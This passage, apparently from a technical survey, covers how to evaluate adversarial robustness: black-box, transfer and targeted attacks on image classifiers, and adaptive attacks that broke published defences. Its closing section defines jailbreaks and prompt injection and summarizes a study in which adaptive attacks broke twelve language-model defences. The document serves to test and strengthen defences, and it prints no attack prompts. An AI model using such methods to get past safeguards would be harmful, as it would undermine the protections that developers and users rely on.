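where $h$ is a small number and $e_j$ changes only that value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries. Later attacks save queries by testing random directions instead of every value in turn.

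Estimating the gradient doesn't always get around masking. If the model in the third row of the table above returns only rounded probabilities, a small input change doesn't affect its output, so the estimated gradient is also zero. Carlini and colleagues warn that ZOO may fail when the loss is difficult to optimize. They say another attack, SPSA, can work on such models but is hard to tune. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, but it still needs informative scores.

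A defence can also alter the scores directly, and *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) mentions one that does this to misdirect score-based attacks while preserving accuracy on clean images. Decision-based attacks don't use the scores, so they are a useful second check. Carlini and colleagues say that defences have fewer ways to block such attacks by accident. They add that Boundary Attack often finds adversarial examples about as close to the original image as those from the best white-box attacks, though it needs many more queries. Black-box attacks can easily take over 100,000 queries per image.

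Randomness is a problem for both kinds of query-based attack, because a change in the output may be due to chance. Croce and Hein tested the randomized defence by Wang and colleagues (2019), which has 82.39% clean accuracy, and measured 48.81% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 78.61% under Square Attack. They gave Square Attack only 1,000 iterations instead of the usual 5,000, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't take Square Attack's failure on a randomized model as evidence that the model's gradients are sound.

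Transfer attacks avoid these difficulties because they search on a substitute model instead of the target, which may be why one beat AutoAttack on the randomized classifier mentioned earlier. Their weakness is that their success depends on the substitute. Carlini and colleagues recommend one that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, the network without those layers is a good choice. They also suggest trying a strong adversarially trained model, or several substitutes at once, and using images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

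The checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes a gradient-free, a decision-based and a transfer attack, but they don't expect any of these to be the strongest. A gradient-free attack should almost always do worse than a gradient-based one, and there should be very few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If there are more, the evaluator should look for what those inputs have in common and find out why the white-box attacks failed on them.

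Because the aim is to find a fault, a slow attack doesn't have to run on the whole test set. If a decision-based attack would break 5% of the images that the gradient-based attacks missed, a random sample of 100 of those images has more than a 99% chance of including at least one that it breaks. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate of robust accuracy, but it is enough to show that the white-box attacks need improving.

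None of these attacks provides much evidence of white-box robustness on its own. DeepSec's results came entirely from transfer attacks, and most of the defences it tested had no robustness to the best white-box attacks.

### Square Attack on MNIST and elsewhere

Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. On the ninth, targeted Auto-PGD already reduced robust accuracy to zero. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the eight models.

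| MNIST model | Best gradient-based attack | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues (2019) | 93.56 | 88.00 | 87.99 |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 94.16 | 90.86 | 90.85 |
| Wong and colleagues (2020) | 86.34 | 83.07 | 82.93 |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 94.58 | 91.42 | 91.40 |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 90.57 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

After Square Attack had run, the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy on these models by at most a further 0.14 points. Without Square Attack, the evaluation would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least two points on each model.

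The survey's main results also cover 37 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but Square Attack was the strongest member on only one of them, Xiao and colleagues' network. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues (2019), accuracy was 46.8% under Square Attack and 27.7% under targeted Auto-PGD.

The MNIST results suggest, by the test that Carlini and colleagues propose, that these models mask their gradients to some extent. The budget of 0.3 may also matter, because it is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and the gradient at any one point therefore describes less of the region that the attacker may search. Either way, how often an attack performs best on one dataset is a poor guide to its value on another. Evaluators need Square Attack to get an accurate figure on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they need it mainly in case the model resembles Xiao and colleagues'.

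### Attackers who can only query the model

Some threat models limit the attacker to the model's outputs, as with an online image-recognition service. The choice of attacks then depends on what the attacker can send, see and prepare in advance. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt, how much the model returns, how closely the attacker's data match the training data, and how much data the attacker has.

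Attackers differ in how freely they can query a model. Someone writing malware may have no way to test it on the victim's filter, which leaves only transfer attacks. An attacker who owns a device with an encrypted model inside can query it without limit. Most online services fall in between, because they restrict the rate of queries or charge for them, and many queries may look suspicious.

The outputs an attacker can see matter just as much. A service may return only a label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all classes. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that see every score succeeded almost 100% of the time. They consider partial scores the most likely case for real services, but only one of the attacks they surveyed was designed for that case.

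They adapted Square Attack to use only the top class's score and allowed it up to 100,000 queries. It did much better than the existing attack for this setting, but SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignores the score, mostly did better still. The score should help the attacker, but the attacks that use it are not yet good enough. The argument for white-box attacks fails for the same reason. An evaluator should therefore include both attacks designed for exactly the information the service provides and attacks that need less.

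A substitute model can save an attacker many queries. Suya and colleagues compared three score-based attacks for an attacker with four substitutes.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, without the substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, which takes search directions from the substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

Hybrid-Square first tries adversarial examples made on the substitutes, then runs Square Attack only on the images where these fail. If a transfer attempt uses one query and the remaining images are of average difficulty, an average of 117 queries means that about 95% of the images needed only the first step. A fair comparison gives every attack the same resources, but the paper that introduced ODS-RGF compared it with Square Attack alone, which does not use the substitutes.

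Evaluators also have to decide how long to run transfer attacks. Researchers often stop after a fixed number of steps, such as 10 or 40. Suya and colleagues found that one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with more steps. Success on the substitute model didn't indicate when to stop, because the attacks fooled it almost immediately, long before they had their full effect on the target. On an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time instead of steps, since an attacker with no query access can still compute for as long as their hardware allows.

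#### Results on well-defended models

Many of these attacks look much weaker against good defences. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) built the largest collection, *BlackboxBench*, with 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks, and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Djilani and colleagues object that even *BlackboxBench* did not test the newest attacks against the strongest defences, and that most papers proposing black-box attacks use undefended targets and large budgets.

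They tested black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Against an undefended ResNet50, a standard image network, three recent attacks (LGV, BASES and TREMBA) succeeded on 81% to 90% of images. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, against an adversarially trained ResNet50 and against Swin-L, a much larger network with a stronger defence.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet50 | Swin-L |
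|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The whole model | 43.84 | 25.98 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| TREMBA | Queries and substitutes | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| LGV | A substitute | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| BASES | Queries and substitutes | 2.83 | 1.26 |

TREMBA and BASES used both queries and substitute models but did far worse than Square Attack, which uses only queries. Both search only among changes derived from the substitutes, and here all the substitutes were undefended. Hybrid-Square is safer in this respect because it falls back on an ordinary Square Attack whenever the substitutes fail.

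When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate on the defended Swin-L model rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. One substitute was a smaller network of the same design as the target and came from the same research group, so some of the gain may come from that resemblance. But the success rate of another attack, GHOST, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% with a single robust substitute of a different design. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage points. An evaluator who doesn't know which substitutes an attacker would choose should therefore try both robust and standard ones.

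White-box results predicted black-box results fairly well, with one notable exception. A defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second of the nine models under AutoAttack, but did worse against several transfer attacks than much older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the undefended substitute models. The argument for white-box attacks compares two attackers on the same model, so it doesn't rule out a change in how models rank. An evaluator choosing between defences for a query-only service therefore needs to run black-box attacks on each.

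#### Counting queries across several attacks

A query limit also changes what the per-input worst case means. If an evaluator runs three attacks with 10,000 queries each and counts an input as broken when any of them succeeds, the result describes an attacker with 30,000 queries. For an attacker limited to $Q$ queries per input, the numbers $q_a$ allotted to the attacks must satisfy

$$\sum_{a \in A} q_a \le Q.$$

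The order of the attacks also matters, since the attacker can stop at the first success. Transfer attempts are a sensible start because each uses only one query, and a score-based or decision-based attack can use the remaining queries. Reporting the success rate at several values of $Q$ lets readers apply the result to services with different query limits.

White-box results are worth reporting even for a service that keeps its model private, because attackers may obtain the parameters or train a close copy by querying the service. Copying can be slow. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million queries for CIFAR-10 models, but an attacker has to do it only once. On the adversarially trained ResNet50, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images and the best black-box attack on 16.05%. About 28 percentage points of that model's apparent robustness therefore depend on its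 parameters staying secret and on nobody finding a better black-box attack.

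## Targeted and untargeted attacks

Attacks aimed at particular classes often break images that untargeted attacks miss, even though causing any wrong answer is never harder than causing a chosen one, since the chosen answer is also wrong. The idea that an untargeted attack makes targeted ones unnecessary is therefore sound for attackers but can fail for the particular attacks an evaluator runs. The same is true of the argument for running only white-box attacks.

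For an input with correct class $y$, let $d_t$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model answer $t$. The smallest change that produces any wrong answer is then

$$d_{\text{any}} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t,$$

which is at most $d_t$ for every wrong class. Carlini and Wagner accordingly describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

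*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) notes that earlier papers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. They may disagree partly because "stronger" can refer to an attack's goal or to its search method. Causing a specific wrong prediction is harder than causing any wrong prediction, but a search that targets several classes in turn may be better at finding any wrong prediction.

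### Two ways to score a targeted run

Whether a targeted run that aims at class $t$ and returns the image $x'$ counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants any wrong answer, the target only guides the search, and the run succeeds whenever $f(x') \neq y$. If the attacker needs the answer $t$, the run succeeds only when $f(x') = t$.

Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as successful only if the model predicts the chosen label. Croce and Hein, in AutoAttack, and Scionis and colleagues use a looser rule and count any misclassification that a targeted run produces.

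Suppose a targeted attack makes a model assign 30 of 100 images to the target class and 10 to other wrong classes. Its success rate is 40% if any misclassification counts and 30% if only the target class counts. If a table lists the 30% beside an untargeted attack's 35%, the targeted attack looks weaker although it caused more misclassifications. An average over a list like DeepSec's, with eight untargeted and eight targeted attacks, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

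Taking the worst case for each input doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker who needs a stop sign read as a speed limit gains nothing if the model reads it as a billboard. An evaluator testing for that attacker must count that result as a failed attack. For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, every targeted success also counts. An evaluator who records the label the model gives each final image can compute results for both attackers from the same runs.

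### Why aiming at a class helps the search

Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another. Carlini and colleagues point out that neither objective is simply the inverse of the other, and suggest trying both.

An untargeted attack can miss an adversarial example that a targeted attack finds. In a made-up model with one pixel and three classes, the attacker may change the pixel by any amount $c$ between −1 and 1. The score of wrong class A is $1 - 0.5c$ below the correct class's score, and the score of wrong class B is $2 + 2.5c$ below it. At the original image, where $c = 0$, A is the closest rival, so an untargeted attack with the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss raises $c$ to narrow A's gap. It ends at $c = 1$, where A's score is still 0.5 too low. An attack targeting B lowers $c$ and succeeds once $c$ falls below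 −0.8.

Random restarts help, but less reliably than targeted runs. The untargeted attack moves in the right direction only if it starts below −1/3, which happens a third of the time, so five random starts succeed in about 87% of cases. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. Cross-entropy happens to move in the right direction from the original image, because its gradient also includes B's steep slope. If all the scores were ten times larger, it too would follow A.

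*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) turns this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. At each restart, it picks a new target $t$ and maximises $z_t - z_y$, the target's score minus the correct class's score. In the paper's illustration, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time and MultiTargeted 100%. Two starts would give a 75% success rate if each had an even chance of heading towards an adversarial example. In a more extreme illustration, ordinary PGD succeeds only 25% of the time.

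An attack can also vary its search by changing the loss partway through a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared PGD using one loss with PGD that switches between two or three. The Carlini-Wagner loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but it did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Combining cross-entropy with one or both of the other two losses always beat using any loss in the combination alone. Some of the benefit of targeted runs may therefore come simply from using several objectives.

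### The comparison behind AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested targeted and untargeted versions of two attacks before choosing the members of AutoAttack. The untargeted versions used five random restarts, and the targeted versions used the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image as targets. Any misclassification counted as a success for both versions.

For Auto-PGD, they had to adapt the DLR loss. Replacing the closest rival with a target $t$ in the numerator is not enough. If $t$ has the third-highest score, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss stays at −1 and gives the attack no direction. The targeted version therefore uses a different denominator:

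$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

Suppose the class scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the correct class scores 5 and the target class scores 1. The loss is $-4/4.5$, or about −0.89, and it now changes as the target's score rises.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, and targeted FAB did so in 29 of 32. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the models, including some exceptions.

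| Model | Auto-PGD with DLR, untargeted | Auto-PGD with DLR, targeted | FAB, untargeted | FAB, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Wang (2020), CIFAR-10 | 48.41 | 35.93 | 38.88 | 35.41 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019), CIFAR-10 | 60.64 | 59.54 | 60.62 | 60.12 |
| Shafahi and colleagues (2019), CIFAR-10 | 44.56 | 41.64 | 42.90 | 43.44 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 31.27 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 79.28 |
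| Madry and colleagues (2018), MNIST | 89.75 | 90.57 | 91.75 | 93.69 |

Across the 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the median gap between the targeted and untargeted versions was about 2.8 points for Auto-PGD and 0.4 for FAB. The largest gap was 12.48 points, for Auto-PGD on Kim and Wang's model. FAB probably gains less from targeting because its untargeted version already accounts for the boundary with every wrong class at each step.

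Six of those 24 models had an Auto-PGD gap of more than six points, and on all six the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD also did at least eight points worse than the targeted version. Large gaps thus tend to occur where an ordinary untargeted loss guides the attack poorly, as in the three-class example.

The targeted attack used more computation in this comparison. At AutoAttack's setting of 100 steps per run, its nine targets take 900 steps, while the untargeted attack's five restarts take 500. Four more restarts might have closed some of the smaller gaps, but probably not the 12-point gap.

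On MNIST, by contrast, untargeted Auto-PGD did better than the targeted version on six of the nine models, with one tie, and untargeted FAB did better on eight. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions because Square Attack was stronger than either on that dataset. They kept the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD untargeted because it is widely used that way and gave the best results on randomized defences.

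### Datasets with many classes

Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each step, so its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 100 steps would require about 100,000 class gradients. Croce and Hein found untargeted FAB impractical on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeted FAB considers only the boundary between the correct class and the target, so the time and memory needed for each step don't depend on the number of classes.

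The number of possible targets grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so AutoAttack's nine targeted runs try them all. On ImageNet, nine runs cover less than 1% of the 999 wrong classes, so the result depends on which ones the attack picks.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that the highest-scoring classes aren't always the right ones to target. It gives two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but MALT, the paper's own method, succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest scores. Two examples don't establish how often this happens.

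MALT's choice of targets is based on an analysis of linear models. In a linear model, the distance to a class depends on how far its score trails and how quickly the attacker can close the gap, so a class with a high score is not always the closest. In the three-class example, A trails by 1 but gains only 0.5 per unit of change, so reaching it would take a change of 2, twice the budget. B trails by 2 but gains 2.5 per unit, so a change of 0.8 is enough.

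MultiTargeted divides a fixed number of restarts among the targets. With 20 restarts and nine targets, each target gets two runs. With 999 targets, there are too few restarts to try each one, so the paper suggests keeping only the top-ranked classes, which again risks missing the one on which the attack would succeed.

With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong class. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four.

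### When the attacker needs a particular answer

If the target is the attacker's real goal, the result depends heavily on which target the evaluator picks. Carlini and Wagner report three versions:

- The average case picks a wrong class at random for each image. It estimates how an attacker fares when the desired answer has nothing to do with how easy it is to reach.
- The best case attacks every wrong class and keeps the easiest. It answers the same question as an untargeted attack.
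- The worst case attacks every wrong class and keeps the hardest. It shows whether the attacker can obtain any answer they like.

"Best" and "worst" here are from the attacker's point of view. A defender who fears any error should worry about the attacker's best case, so it corresponds to the per-input worst case used for robust accuracy.

The table compares Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack with FGSM and BIM. Each entry is the share of images for which the attack obtained the required label, with no limit on how much it could change the image. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases with 100 randomly chosen targets.

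| Dataset and attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| MNIST, BIM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, BIM | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the best case on ImageNet, FGSM looks as good as Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the same mean distance of 0.004. But with a random target, FGSM almost always fails. An evaluator who judged FGSM by its untargeted results would badly overestimate how often it produces the specific class an attacker wants.

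Even an attack that always succeeds needs larger changes for harder targets. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, the mean l2 distance was 0.32 for the easiest target, 0.96 on average and 2.22 for the hardest. These figures come from a random sample of 100 target classes, which has only about a 10% chance of containing the easiest class for an image and the same chance of containing the hardest. Trying all the targets would probably widen the range.

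Some attacks, such as DeepFool, have no targeted form. *Target Training* compares untargeted attacks with attacks on a random target, so it leaves DeepFool out of the targeted tests. Its comparison cannot show whether targeted search is better than untargeted search at finding a wrong answer of any kind, because a single random target tries only one of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10.

An attack's average success rate across target classes can also hide classes that it rarely reaches. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests a targeted transfer attack built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The attack works for most target classes, but its success rate is relatively low for "road" on CIFAR-100 and for the Labrador retriever on ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the model recognising some classes by features such as colour, which a small change can't easily imitate.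 If the attacker's target is known, the evaluator should therefore test that target specifically.

### Choosing targets, restarts or both

An evaluator with a limited budget must divide it between new targets and new starting points. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on how to do this, because its greedy algorithm could allocate queries to either. The paper also counted any misclassification as a success. The table shows the total queries per image that the algorithm allocated to each kind of run.

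| Norm | Targeted, 4,000-query set | Targeted, 8,000-query set | Targeted, 12,000-query set | Restarts, 12,000-query set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 0 | 2,800 | 5,200 | 5,000 |
| l1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,300 |
| l2 | 0 | 2,200 | 4,700 | 4,000 |
| l-infinity | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8,700 |

The smallest sets used no queries for targeted runs. The largest sets used 43% of their queries for targeted runs under l0 and 39% under l2, but less than 1% under l-infinity and none under l1. By contrast, AutoAttack uses 1,800 of its 1,900 gradient steps for targeted runs.

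Differences between the two tests may explain why the l-infinity result seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's comparison. Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks and scored them over all perturbation budgets, while Croce and Hein used one fixed budget. The greedy algorithm also had to add target classes in order of the model's confidence, and could never give a class more queries than the one ranked above it. Restarts had no such ranking, so adding them may have taken fewer queries. At the usual l-infinity budget, AutoAttack still did slightly better on average than the largest selected set, possibly in part because of its targeted runs.

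The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks should depend first on the attacker's goal. If the attacker needs a particular answer, the evaluator should target that answer in every run and count only that answer as a success. If the attacker's preferred answer is unknown, it makes sense to report the average and worst cases across possible target answers, separately from robust accuracy.

If any misclassification counts as a success, the choice between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the number of classes and the computing budget. For up to about 4,000 queries per image, the 2026 results favour untargeted minimum-norm attacks with a few restarts. With more queries, a large share should go to targeted runs under l0 and l2, while restarts seem to be the better use under l1 and l-infinity. Croce and Hein's results are more relevant to measuring robust accuracy at a single l-infinity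 perturbation budget, and they favour targeted Auto-PGD except on MNIST.

The evaluator can target every wrong class when there are only about ten classes. If there are hundreds, it is better to target the top-ranked classes first and then use any remaining computation on lower-ranked classes whose scores rise quickly. At a fixed perturbation budget, only images that no earlier attack has broken need these extra runs. If an untargeted attack has already broken half the images, nine targeted runs of 100 steps on the rest add at most 450 steps per image, averaged over all images.

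## Fixed lists and attacks adapted to the defence

With a fixed list, the evaluator chooses the targets, restarts and black-box attacks in advance and runs the same attacks on every model. Researchers developed these attacks against earlier models, so a new defence can stop all of them without being robust. The alternative is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs or tunes after studying the defence under test.

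### How a defence can beat a whole list

Some fixed lists consist of stored inputs, such as a file of prompts that once made a language model give harmful answers. A filter that recognised those prompts would pass the test but might not block any others. DeepSec's evaluation had a similar weakness, because it replayed images made for undefended models. Other lists consist of algorithms that search for new adversarial examples on each model, like the four in AutoAttack. These are harder to beat, but a defence can still beat them by disrupting the search or by detecting features that the resulting images share.

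A small detail in a defence's code can disrupt the search. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence by Verma and Swami (2019) whose code in effect took the exponential of a value and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable, and removing them was enough to break the defence.

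A detector by Roth and colleagues (2019) relied on shared features instead. It assumes that noise disturbs the model's answer more on an adversarial image than on an ordinary one. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $i$, it measures how far the predicted class's lead shrinks when it adds random noise $\eta$ to the image:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

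The detector rejects the image if the lead over any class shrinks by more than a threshold. This table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 3, but they follow the pattern that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | Rejected |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
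| Adapted attack | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepted |

PGD makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer, so that class's lead over the others is abnormally large. Carlini-Wagner minimises the change to the image, so the result lies next to the class boundary, where a little noise flips the label. The detector catches both, but an attacker need not produce either kind of image. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Against the new attack, the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images.

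A defence can also beat a fixed list of attacks through trial and error. Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes to a model, none of which makes it more robust, and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping the standard attacks by accident. There is a 64% chance that at least one change will stop them, and the researcher is likely to publish that one.

Attacks can overfit to particular defences in the same way. *RobustBench* notes that researchers commonly test new l-infinity attacks on the same two sets of public models, and warns that some attacks may already overfit to those models.

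### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They wanted to know whether those tests were good enough.

They chose 13 defences from recent editions of the leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate an idea clearly, and where they expected two defences to fail in identical situations, they took only one. They published the results for every defence they chose. Their attacks substantially weakened all 13, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. Before publishing, they contacted each defence's developers. One group didn't reply, and all the others agreed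 that the attacks worked.

The table gives the results for two of the defences, Xiao and colleagues' network and Roth and colleagues' detector.

| Defence | Original claim | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, ordinary training | 13.1% robust accuracy | 0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, adversarial training | 50.0% robust accuracy | 0.16% |
| Roth and colleagues, detector | 71.4% of adversarial images detected | 0% |

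Xiao and colleagues had designed their network to make gradients useless, so they also tested it with adversarial images made against a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues object that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so this test could hardly have refuted a claim of 50% robust accuracy. The gradient attacks in the original evaluation ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

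Running PGD for 400 steps didn't solve the problem, because the loss jumped around and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The successful attack took 100 steps and averaged the gradient at each one over 20,000 random points around the current image. That is two million gradients per image, roughly a thousand times as many as AutoAttack uses. The attack also showed that the defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training, which alone leaves accuracy far above 0.16%.

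AutoAttack had measured 18.50% for a different network of the same kind. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a fixed set of attacks can expose most of a defence's weakness and still make it look partly robust.

Most of the original papers included an attack described as adaptive. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Roth and colleagues, for instance, averaged PGD's gradient over the noise, a standard technique against randomized defences. That made the adversarial images less sensitive to noise, but PGD still pushed the model's confidence abnormally high.

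The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques. They stayed as close as they could to ordinary gradient descent and concentrated on finding the right loss. They list six lessons that recur across the defences, such as attacking the whole defence at once or targeting only its most important part. No lesson applied to more than seven of the 13 defences, which supports their view that no single attack would have been enough.

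They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all 13 isn't an estimate of how often defences fail. But it is consistent with earlier results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that Carlini and Wagner had already used adaptive attacks to evade ten detection methods. It lists adversarial training among the defences that have held up, though adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs and gives little protection outside the threat model used in training.

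### The case for a fixed list

The DeepSec team objected that adaptive attacks depend on skill and that nobody can prove one is the best. On the project's code repository, they suggested treating adaptation as a separate research topic and pointed out that users could run DeepSec's attacks on most defended models by swapping the model file. Carlini replied in March 2019 that the security community had required adaptive attacks since its beginnings, and that a discussion thread wouldn't resolve such a basic disagreement.

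Swapping the file would have been an improvement, because the attacks would then have searched on the defended model, but it wouldn't have made them adaptive. The same 16 algorithms would have run unchanged on every defence, including defences that happened to disrupt them.

A stronger argument for fixed lists is that attackers differ in skill. If an expert spends a month on defence A and a student spends a weekend on defence B, the two robust accuracies depend as much on the attackers as on the defences. A fixed list applies the same attacks to every defence, anyone can rerun it, and it takes hours of computing instead of weeks of work.

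Finding people to do the work is also a problem. RobustML, a website that collected defences and outside evaluations of them, ran no standard attack. *RobustBench* reports that outside evaluations arrived too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field. One likely reason is that researchers get little credit for them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) remark in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break about 8 to 13 defences at a time.

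However, the objection about reproducibility applies mainly to adaptive attacks that fail. A successful attack is a program that anyone can run, and Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all of theirs. Its result is valid even if another person might not have thought of the attack. When an adaptive attack fails, readers have to judge how hard the attacker tried. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their first guesses and unsuccessful attempts as well as the final attacks, and an evaluator who reports a failure should do the same.

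### RobustBench's entry conditions

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, builds on Croce and Hein's idea of using AutoAttack as a minimal test. It accepts only the kinds of model on which a fixed set of attacks tends to work. The description published with *RobustBench*'s software, whose newest listed models date from 2024, keeps the original paper's three conditions.

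| Entry condition | Why a fixed set struggles without it |
|---|---|
| Gradients are generally not zero | Gradient attacks fail, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker |
| The model has no randomness | The answer can vary between runs, and averaging gradients may not be enough |
| The model runs no optimization loop when classifying | Gradients through the loop are very difficult or slow to compute |

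The reasoning is that defences outside these limits often do little more than mask gradients. RobustBench recognises defences with mathematical guarantees as an exception.

The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on authors' figures. If the software flags a result as potentially unreliable, the team runs its own adaptive tests and asks others to do the same. It accepts stronger attack results from anyone, for any model, and publishes the lowest known robust accuracy. It also promises to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently does better on many models with similar compute.

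In the *RobustBench* paper, the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and including outside results from the MultiTargeted attack lowered these by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This shows that AutoAttack was nearly as strong as the best general-purpose attacks on those models, but not how well an attack adapted to them would do.

The conditions don't exclude every defence that hides its gradients. Xiao and colleagues' network meets them because it has no randomness or optimization loop, and its gradients are misleading but not zero. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard included it. The conditions also exclude some defences that might be robust. RobustBench acknowledges that this could bias the leaderboard, but puts reliable figures ahead of admitting every defence. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore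 not evidence of whether it is robust, and someone still has to test it by hand.

### Fixed and adapted attacks on language models

Evaluators of language models face the same choice. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for a user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most defences against these attacks had been tested only against stored prompts from earlier work or general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. They consider this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

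The researchers tested 12 defences of widely varying design. For each defence, they followed the original paper's procedure, sometimes added a benchmark, and used the attack they thought most likely to work. Their options were three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automatic grader.

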